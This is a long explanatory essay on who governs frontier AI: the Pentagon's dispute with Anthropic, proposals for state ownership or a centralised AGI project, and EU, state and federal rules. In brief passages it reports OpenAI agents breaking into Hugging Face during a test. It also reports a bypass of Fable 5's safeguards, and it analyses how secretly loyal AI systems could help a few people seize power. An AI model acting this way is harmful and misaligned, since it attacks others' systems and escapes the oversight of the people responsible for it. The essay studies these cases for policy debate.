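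Most of the government's arguments support switching to another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with and both courts would have allowed. They offer much weaker support for the label and none for a ban on unrelated business. The government's best reply is that contractors build Claude into their own products, so ending its own contract with Anthropic would not have removed Claude from military systems. But Lin pointed out that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict the use of barred subcontractors. The government would have a stronger reason to compel a supplier if every capable one refused, but it had other suppliers.

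### Restraint without a mandate

In this dispute the company asked for more restraint than the state did. Its refusal put the $200 million agreement in doubt, and the company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Because the company risked these losses, its refusal is better evidence of responsibility than a safety policy that its author has lost nothing by following.

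But Anthropic's restraint was narrow. It had already dropped most of its other military restrictions, and it may drop its objection to autonomous weapons as models improve. In the same month, it gave up its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The Pentagon had asked for permission, but it had not announced any plan to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or to let Claude choose whom to kill. The dispute shows that Anthropic wanted firmer written limits than the Pentagon did, but it is weaker evidence of how either would have behaved.

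Anthropic set those limits without a mandate from anyone. Its exclusions would have protected people who had no say in them, and the company could have dropped them whenever it chose. The government did have a mandate, but in Lin's view it used its power unlawfully. Outsiders could learn how it had used that power because the dispute went to court, where the government had to file its reasons publicly. They still cannot learn what Claude did in the Maduro operation, and neither can Anthropic unless the military tells it.

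A single dispute is also a poor guide to states and companies in general. It involved one administration, which was openly hostile to the company, and one company that had made caution part of its identity. Governments can also be the ones to set limits, as when Nixon gave up germ weapons or when Cambridge's council imposed safety rules on biotechnology firms. Refusals are easier to notice than agreements, because a company that accepted the Pentagon's terms without complaint had no reason to sue and so left no court record of what it was willing to allow.

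## 2024 to 2026: proposals to put advanced AI under government ownership or direction

On the weekend after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, Sam Altman wrote that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. He added that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory.

David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute took up the remark in Open Forum's *Gods and demons*. He argues that a democratic state has a legitimacy no company can have, because it exists to serve all its people and answers to them, while companies exist to sell products and make profits. His argument supports public control in general, but the proposals made since 2024 differ widely in the powers they would give governments.

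| Form | Who owns the developer | What the government could decide |
|---|---|---|
| State-run project | The government | Everything about its own models; nothing about private ones unless it also restricts those |
| Compelled contract | Private shareholders | Which orders the company fills first, and perhaps on what terms |
| Nationalisation | The government | Everything, on paper |
| Allied public-private partnership | Companies, with public money from several countries | Mostly what the leading government wants, after consulting its partners |
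| Minority stake | Mostly private shareholders | Only what the share agreement allows, which may be nothing |

A state-run project differs from a centralised project, in which only one body is allowed to train the most capable models in a country or alliance. A government could build its own models and still let private companies compete. It could also create a centralised project without owning anything, by licensing one company and forbidding others to compete.

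### A Manhattan Project on paper

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would take over AGI research by about 2028 and move a few hundred researchers to a secure site. That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

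The commission's plan was less radical than its name suggested. The commission asked Congress to fund long-term contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give AI the highest priority for supplies. The companies would have kept their shareholders and probably control over most of their decisions. These terms were far looser than those DuPont worked under during the Second World War.

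Critics of the analogy point out that nuclear weapons are unusual. Armies depend just as much on steel, electricity and jet engines, but governments buy these from private industry and keep only the last few steps secret. Whether AGI is more like a bomb or more like electricity depends on how much work it takes to turn a general model into a weapon. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which suggests that cyberattacks may require little extra work. Other military uses need secret data and special equipment, which a government can guard without owning the model's developer.

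In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) would rather copy the Apollo programme than the Manhattan Project. Martell is a former chief AI officer of the Pentagon. They estimate that each programme cost about 0.4 percent of US economic output a year, equivalent to some $100 billion a year today. The Manhattan Project was secret, military and devoted to a single use, whereas Apollo was public and civilian. They expect a secret AGI project to lose public trust and provoke a military race with China. Their alternative would spread AI through the economy and fund safety research and other technical approaches that companies neglect.

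Apollo's openness did help outsiders to question it. After a launch pad fire killed three astronauts in 1967, congressional committees held hearings on what had gone wrong. But Apollo was also a race against the Soviet Union, so an open, civilian project can still face pressure to move quickly.

### What the US government builds

The US government mostly buys AI and supplies computing. The Energy Department's laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers and train models for scientific research. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the department to link its computers and data into a platform for AI-driven science, called the Genesis Mission. Even this effort relies on private partners such as Nvidia and Oracle, which agreed to build the department a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil gives staff access to commercial models. No federal agency is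 known to have trained a general model that rivals those of the leading companies.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders wanted federal agencies to build an AI model. In *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, published on Schneier on Security in 2023, they argued that a publicly built model could respond to public needs and give small businesses something to build on. They estimated that the computing for one competitive training run would cost upwards of $100 million, which a government could easily afford. Staying at the frontier has since become far more expensive. In January 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on computing and data for researchers, and Anthropic's long-term commitments in November 2026 were about 350 times that amount.

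A public model can still be useful if it is less capable than the leading ones. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model whose weights, training data and methods anyone can inspect. People can use it instead of the companies' products, but it does not give Switzerland any power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

### Taking over the companies

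The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for a government takeover in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published that October. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and its owners to oligarchs. He cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent. He says outsiders cannot tell whether such people are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud.

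Some readers took the column as a call to bail out the companies. Ackerman replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He calls the matter a question of sovereignty and wants the government to use the Defense Production Act.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is poorly suited to confiscating companies. It lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of other work, but Congress let his power to requisition property under the act lapse in 1953. In 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to do so without Congress. Congress could pass a law to take over the AI companies, but the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier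 AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that paying the market price would cost trillions of dollars.

The Act might still let a president centralise AI without buying anyone out, because it gives him some power to allocate scarce materials and services. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that he could direct so many AI chips to one government project that no other developer could train a frontier model. She notes that lawyers dispute whether he could do this without approval from Congress or the courts. Belfield reads the Act more narrowly, as a way to get government orders filled first.

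Ownership would also give the government less authority than it appears to. Researchers could resign from a nationalised company, and the threat of resignations made OpenAI's board back down in 2023. Belfield expects strict security to drive some researchers away, because staff might have to accept intrusive vetting and limits on foreign travel, and work in windowless rooms without their phones.

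People harmed by a nationalised developer could find it harder to win in court than those harmed by a private one, because sovereign immunity might defeat their claims, as it did those of the families downwind of the Nevada test site. Congress could waive immunity and set up a compensation fund, but it would have to do so in the law that nationalised the companies.

Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the state owns AI companies, and "soft" forms, such as the state holding shares in them. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he describes markets as a way for rival firms to discover what works. Under state ownership, he argues, officials would decide which firms and technical approaches to support. He also sees risks to free speech and innovation, and would rather address AI's problems through broad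 taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

Thierer is probably right that officials would choose worse products than competing firms do. Safety is different, because customers cannot reward a company for protecting strangers if they never learn of the danger. After the American reactor sales, the new owners' pursuit of profit did no visible harm to safety, but a regulator could close their plants, so the sales support only a narrower version of his view.

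### Shares, seats and vetoes

In June 2026 Trump said the US government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Financial Express' *Why does OpenAI want the US government to own a 5% stake* reports that he called government ownership of AI companies "a beautiful thing". The next month, OpenAI was reportedly discussing a plan for each leading developer to give 5 percent of its shares to a public fund modelled on Alaska's, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend.

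Senator Bernie Sanders went much further, proposing a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, according to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026). The government would get voting rights, board seats and the power to block decisions that harm the public. The columnist calls the plan the worst idea of Sanders's career and argues that training models on human writing does not by itself entitle the public to a share of the companies.

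OpenAI's plan would share wealth, while Sanders's would also transfer decision rights. The size of a government's stake is a poor guide to how much control comes with it. The U.S. government took 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 but no seat on the board. At U.S. Steel, it holds a single "golden share" that lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. A government with 5 percent of the shares would also have little control at Anthropic, where the founders can outvote other shareholders, or at OpenAI, where the foundation appoints the directors.

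Trump's administration has already acquired stakes in many other companies. The Cato Institute counted 41, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals, including rights to buy shares later, worth around $30 billion in total. Congress did not approve the programme. Analysts told Mint that many of the deals rest on untested legal authority.

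Tad DeHaven of Cato compares the government to a referee with a financial interest in one of the teams. If a public fund owned 5 percent of an AI company worth $1 trillion, a safety rule that reduced the company's value by a tenth would cost the fund $5 billion. Officials might hesitate to impose the rule, even if it prevented much greater harm. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict when it both promoted and regulated reactors.

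Kalash, in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes reducing the conflict by giving a separate fund small stakes with limited voting rights and keeping its managers away from regulators. This would make interference less likely but give up most of the control that Sanders wants. A licence with conditions does more than a dividend to reduce the risk of a dangerous release.

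### One Western project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compared a single Western AGI project with several competing ones in terms of racing, the concentration of power and security against theft.

Hadshar and Davidson expect centralisation to reduce racing within the West, though perhaps not by much. A single project would have no Western rivals, but its internal teams might race one another, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because companies look for faults in one another's systems and want to appear more responsible.

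Centralising AI development could either reduce or intensify racing between the United States and China. Pooling all Western chips might speed up the American project and give it a larger lead. That lead could let it slow down at the most dangerous stage, when AI begins to surpass people. But China might respond by centralising too, or by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project down. If politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to order a pause.

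A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could draw on the government's expertise, but it would also be a more valuable target. If it grew larger than all the separate projects combined, it might also have more staff and buildings to protect. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project's model weights would be harder to steal. The added security would probably do more to stop criminals than to stop China, which has the resources and the motive to keep trying.

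The one effect they are fairly sure about is that the project would concentrate power. It would control more resources than any single company does now, and no competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It could also withhold its best systems from everyone else, whereas competing companies have to sell theirs. It would work more closely with the president than several companies could. Rules might require it to share access, but its leaders could abandon those rules once they were powerful enough.

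This is why Hadshar and Davidson lean against centralisation. They expect little benefit on the other points and do not know of a design that would reliably restrain a centralised project. They have low confidence in this view because they cannot measure most of these effects and the answer depends on which danger is greater. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many of their colleagues do.

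Suppose, to use invented figures, that centralisation would cut the risk of losing control of AI by a fifth but add three percentage points to the risk of dictatorship. If the risk of losing control starts at 10 percent, centralisation removes two points and adds three, so it does more harm than good. If it starts at 50 percent, centralisation removes ten points and adds three, so it is well worth it.

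Later events weaken two of their assumptions. They hoped that competition would raise safety standards, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since revised their policies to let each do less if its rivals do less. They also thought that several companies could protect their model weights well enough, but by 2025 most of the companies that had promised to do so had published no evidence of it. But a state project would not necessarily be safer from spies, since Soviet agents stole a great deal from the Manhattan Project.

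The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports their concern about power. Anthropic could refuse to allow mass surveillance because it was independent, and its refusal forced the government to defend its position in court. Staff of a single state project could object internally, but no outside supplier could refuse. But the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, so having several companies did not prevent the use Anthropic objected to.

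Hadshar and Davidson do not think rising training costs make a single project inevitable. If the revenue from AGI were more than twice the cost of building it, two developers could split the revenue and both make money. They also think that having a good version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between one project and several. In one compromise, a central project would only train and test the basic models, and private companies would adapt slightly weaker versions and sell access to them.

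### Secrecy and the risk of a coup

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who left OpenAI in 2024, has argued that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical. Only a closed project's own few specialists could check whether its models were under control. They would work under pressure from leaders who wanted the project to succeed, without thousands of outside scientists to point out their mistakes. He meant both state projects and companies that share their secrets with a few officials.

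Earlier secret programmes give his argument mixed support. The physicists who calculated whether an atomic explosion would ignite the air got the right answer without outside review, but an outside researcher found the flaw in the Clipper chip soon after the government adopted it. An AGI project would have to answer many more questions than the physicists did, with less settled science. Publishing training methods would help rivals and criminals. A developer can avoid much of that risk by keeping its weights and methods secret while publishing its safety tests, the rules it trains its models to follow and its reasons for thinking the models safe.

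Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safeguards for a project that remains partly secret. Technical experts would sit on a board with authority from Congress to refuse a new training run. Staff could trigger an emergency pause or object anonymously through a representative. Warnings would travel through a channel modelled on one that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, the 1959 channel cut the time for urgent news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

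This follows Fama and Jensen's principle that the people who propose a decision should not also approve it. But nearly everyone involved would work for the same government. Even the powerful Joint Committee on Atomic Energy came to share the goals of the agency it supervised. A board would be harder to capture if Congress chose some members from outside the field and let them report to courts or legislators without the project's permission.

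In 2025, Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden examined a worse possibility, that AI might help a few people seize power. A coup has always needed soldiers and officials to obey, and it can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that do their work would remove this obstacle. Their paper describes several routes. Leaders could openly build systems that obey them personally, someone could secretly train systems to have such loyalties, or a small group could keep the best systems to itself for planning and cyberattacks.

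A centralised project makes the last route easier because no one else has comparable systems. It also makes hidden loyalties harder to discover. But company executives could attempt the same thing, and several companies together have more executives than one project does. Spreading AI across several developers therefore leaves some danger, though a group trying to seize power would probably face others with similar tools.

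### Belfield's allied project

Belfield prefers a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies such as Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. He models it on the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft and allied countries share the cost. He ranks three kinds of project from best to worst.

| Criterion | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people accept it as fair | 3 | 2 | 1 |
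| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: releases only well-tested systems | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial: avoids harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: unlikely to provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse by its operator | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ranks add up to 10 for the allied project and 16 for each of the others, so the table gives no overall reason to prefer a national project to private companies. A national project looks better on legitimacy, security and safety, but worse on everything else.

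These are Belfield's own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to a debate. Adding ranks also treats narrow and wide differences alike. Feasibility should not count as just one of seven criteria, because an allied project that never starts has none of the other advantages. If a successful allied project were worth 10 and well-regulated companies were worth 4, a 20 percent chance of success would give the project an expected value of 2, unless regulated companies were still available when it failed.

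The allied project's advantage also depends on how much power the allies would have. Belfield argues that a president would find it harder to misuse AI if other governments had to agree. But he expects the United States to consult its partners and make the decisions itself. The computers would be in the United States, under American guard. An ally could withdraw its money and staff, but by then the United States might no longer need them.

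Elsewhere in the paper, Belfield describes a technique that would give allies a real veto, because the chips for a large training run would start only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic key. The United States could agree to this for the allied project, though Belfield worries that joint decisions could lead to gridlock. Without the veto, the allied project would be closer to the national project that he ranks last for misuse.

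Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are more critical of a US national project. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI. They rate the risks of losing control of AI, of war and of permanent authoritarian rule as high under such a project. Under light regulation of private companies, they rate the risk of losing control as high and the risks of war and authoritarian rule as medium.

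They also rate the risk of misuse by terrorists and other outsiders as low under a national project, since a closed project could keep such people away from dangerous models. This is compatible with Belfield's concern about misuse by the people in charge, because a government can keep a weapon from criminals and still use it against its own citizens.

### Private companies under party direction

China's government has considerable power over AI companies that it doesn't own. Schneier on Security describes the country's technology giants as "ostensibly private but widely understood to be an extension of the state". This is partly true. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 percent of an important ByteDance subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass security assessments and keep their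 output consistent with "core socialist values".

The Chinese state can also stop a company with little warning. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised them in public. Executives who remember this know what the Communist Party wants even if the government owns no shares in their company.

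But companies still make important decisions. A private hedge fund started and paid for DeepSeek, whose models surprised Western competitors in January 2025. DeepSeek also published its models' weights, so the state could no longer control who used them. In August 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei, a Chinese company. After technical problems, DeepSeek returned to Nvidia's chips for training despite the official pressure.

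In China, private companies mostly start and fund AI work, while the state can block a public release at home. The companies answer to the Party, which can question them and punish them severely if they displease it. The public has no comparable way to do either, because the Party controls the courts and censors the press. State direction of AI companies therefore does not necessarily make them accountable to the people the state governs.

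The American government has also intervened in companies without owning shares in them. Financial Express reports that in June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to its newest models after the government told it to keep certain foreign nationals from using them. In November, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him. According to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026), the White House had allegedly lobbied hard for his return, and Trump said he was open to taking a stake in the company.

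An American company, however, can still challenge the government in an independent court, as Anthropic did with some success. Journalists can report the dispute, and legislators can hold hearings. Whether ownership is public or private is a poor guide to who decides in either country. Outsiders' ability to question the decision depends more on courts and a free press.

### Whom the public trusts

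Surveys of Americans do not show clear support for either governments or companies developing AI. In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 people how much confidence they had in various organisations to develop AI in the public's best interests. Half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, and 49 percent in the US military. Confidence in most technology companies was lower, but still higher than in the federal government. Public trust in a state AI project may therefore depend on which part of the state runs it.

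In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. The questions covered different tasks, so the three-point gap does not show that people would rather leave AI to companies.

Pew got a less negative result in spring 2025, when 44 percent of respondents said they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47 percent said they did not. The later question named the country rather than its government, and a new president had taken office between the two surveys, so the change may have little to do with AI. Neither question asked who should own the developers, and people who trust the government to regulate AI companies may still not want it to run them.

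## 2023 to 2026: public rules for private AI developers

Legislators can leave AI development to private companies and still give a public authority the power to inspect, delay or forbid it. Congress did this for nuclear power in 1954, and reactor owners have needed a licence ever since. The rules for AI are mostly weaker. By December 2026, the European Commission could order a dangerous model off the European market, while California and New York could demand information but not stop a release. The US federal government had shut down a model, even though it had no law on frontier AI.

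### The reporting duty of 2023

President Joe Biden signed the first federal rules for frontier developers on 30 October 2023. His executive order relied on the government's power under the Defense Production Act to collect information from industry. A company had to tell the government if it was training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, more than any known model had used at the time. It also had to report how it protected the model's weights and how the model performed in safety tests. The order did not require anyone to approve the model, so a company could still release it after reporting alarming test results.

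Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025. He could do this without the vote in Congress needed to repeal a law. In a further order that month, he called Biden's policy an obstacle to American leadership in AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). The Commerce Department had drafted but not finished a regulation requiring companies to report every quarter, so their duty to report ended with the order.

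### What Europe and the states require

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. Every developer must document its model and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

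The European Commission can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. It can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer if it refuses. But its authority covers the European market, so an American company could comply and still use the model in the United States.

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier developers. Most of the duties in California's law apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. They must also regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use only internally. The law protects staff who report a catastrophic danger.

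New York's law is similar. The legislature first passed a version that banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose what | All general-purpose developers: documentation and a summary of training data. Those with the riskiest models: also tests and serious incidents | Large frontier developers: a safety framework, a report on each new model, internal risks, and incidents within 15 days | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours |
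| Who audits | The AI Office or experts it appoints | No compulsory outside audit | No compulsory outside audit; a new state office assesses developers |
| Who can stop a model | The Commission, on the European market | Nobody under this law | Nobody under this law |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
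| Start date | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

California's maximum fine is far smaller than the European one. By autumn 2026 Anthropic was earning about $67 billion a year, enough to cover the California fine with about eight minutes of revenue. At that level of revenue, the European maximum would be about $2 billion. A company might pay the California fine without changing anything, though it would still dislike the publicity.

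California's definition of an incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it kills or injures somebody. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 hurt nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fit another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

Companies can also comply only formally. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate. He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would struggle to game if they wanted to.

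### What Washington did without a law

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on frontier models with advanced cyber abilities. Companies could voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The order expressly disclaimed any authority to create a licensing or preclearance requirement, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

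Ten days later the Commerce Department nevertheless barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using the company's Mythos model and Fable 5, a restricted version of it. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. The department used export controls, which had also covered encryption in the 1990s. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

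Fable 5 came back 19 days later. Anthropic had privately agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The government published no rule for other companies to follow, and in October it still had not released its framework for reviewing models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) called this framework a de facto licensing system.

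The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September, is public but voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
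4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and sees that managers fix the problems.

This resembles the split between management and monitoring that Fama and Jensen recommended. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe a test, and a company that ignores the accord breaks no law.

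Anthropic has taken the clearest step since then. Six researchers from METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, have had access similar to employees' since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Anthropic had promised this more than two weeks before the accord, so little of it is due to the accord. The companies also agreed to meet regularly and develop common standards. Until those standards exist, each company can decide for itself what counts as a satisfactory audit.

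### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei called for a federal law built on five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed private testers would test the models and audit the companies.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like that of employees.
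4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. Capabilities could pass set limits only if safeguards improved to match. Otherwise, the authorities could block a model's training or use.

The second and fifth principles would go well beyond the state laws, because the authorities could refuse permission before any harm occurred. The fifth covers training, so it would also apply earlier than the European power of recall. The timing matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them.

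Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor. If a company trained a new model every four months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up half to three quarters of each cycle. The 14-day wait Anthropic is trying out would take up about 12 percent. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks the plan would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human help.

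Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody knows how to predict a model's dangers reliably. They fear that companies would continue much as before, but with official approval (Common Dreams, 2026). An agency could partly guard against this by requiring the company to prove that a model is safe enough and treating an inconclusive test as a failure, though this would probably block some harmless models.

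### OpenAI's thresholds and the proposed ban

A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that even an AI system with the right values could slip beyond human control if it became much more intelligent than people. They proposed limits that would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

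OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a text has *N* words and the model gives the *i*-th word a probability *p<sub>i</sub>* before seeing it, then:

perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p<sub>i</sub>*]

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one in two lowers the score to 2, which is better. In practice, models predict fragments of words, and the score depends on the text and how the model divides it, so companies' figures are hard to compare. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged this difficulty. He also admits that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A model could therefore become more dangerous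 without its score improving.

Amodei welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure of capability. The two plans differ more on who decides. Altman and Brockman want the laboratories to agree on standards, but do not say who would check them or what would happen to a company that broke them. In Bovens's terms, their plan has no forum to hold the laboratories to account. It does address a real problem, since a company that slows down on its own cannot tell whether its competitors are doing the same. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman had said in September that OpenAI welcomed a federal framework but saw no need to wait for one.

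The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September, would go furthest. It would permanently forbid AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal rules were in place. The pause would not require anyone to predict which models are dangerous, but it would also stop harmless work. For the permanent ban, an official would still have to define which abilities count, because existing models already beat most people at some tasks and fail at others.

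Democrats won control of Congress in November, which improves the chances of a law, but Trump can veto one. Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

### Who gains from the rules

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and blamed it for state laws that he said were harming start-ups. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, raised a related objection to Amodei's plan. He said large companies with plenty of lawyers would write the rules and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

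California's $500 million revenue threshold spares most start-ups the cost of compliance, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford to test it. The European threshold isn't based on revenue, so it could apply to a smaller company. Amodei's waiting period raises a harder problem, because it would delay the leading developer most, and a rival two months behind might catch up while Anthropic waited.

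Thresholds do not stop large companies from writing the rules, as Japanese utilities did before Fukushima. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, says Anthropic's lobbyists have supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October 2026. The bill would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. If Bullock is right, the evidence of regulatory capture so far points to rules that are too weak, rather than rules so strict that they shut out competitors.

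In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026), a reply to Amodei's first essay, Dave Karpf argued that a company leading the race should not set its pace. He wrote that the proposals all benefited Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose huge fines.

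Karpf also doubted that the evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argued that an evaluator who earned a fifth of that, working beside employees with the same skills, would eventually apply to join them. If the company's funders paid the evaluators more, the evaluators would have a different reason to go easy on the company. He compared their position to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

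In his second essay, Amodei partly answers the objection by calling for a law that would also bind Anthropic. He does not settle who would pay the evaluators. Congress could fund them through a levy on all frontier developers and require evaluators to wait a few years before joining a company they had inspected. The waiting period would make evaluators even harder to hire, so their pay would have to rise.

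A rule can be good even if the company proposing it has a stake in it. Amodei also promised to make advocating for his five principles one of his top priorities as chief executive. Common Dreams reports Bullock's prediction that Anthropic will in practice keep opposing strong safety laws. Bullock suggests drafting the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether the company supports it, which is a fair test.

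### An official who can halt the work

Le Pogam also complained that Amodei spends pages on making AI behave well and none on the officials who would have a kill switch over it. The Fable 5 order shows the worry is reasonable. Sacks said the government had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only minor, known weaknesses that other models could also find. No official published the evidence, so outsiders could not judge which account was right. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump has cut off access to the world's best AI model* suggested that the administration may have used export controls as a convenient way to target a company it disliked.

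But the officials did this without an AI law. Earlier in 2026 the White House had also refused to let Anthropic give more companies access to Mythos, and Anthropic complied although it was unclear whether the government had the legal power to insist. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, thezvi agrees with critics that such informal vetoes can be worse than formal regulation because they favour companies with connections.

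A statute could make the government's power to order a halt easier to challenge. Congress could list the dangers that justify a halt, require written reasons, set a date on which the order lapses and let a court review it within days. Judges could examine secret evidence in private. A statute would not guarantee wise decisions, and two courts disagreed about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic even with published laws to interpret. But it would give the company, and later the public, specific grounds for disputing an order.

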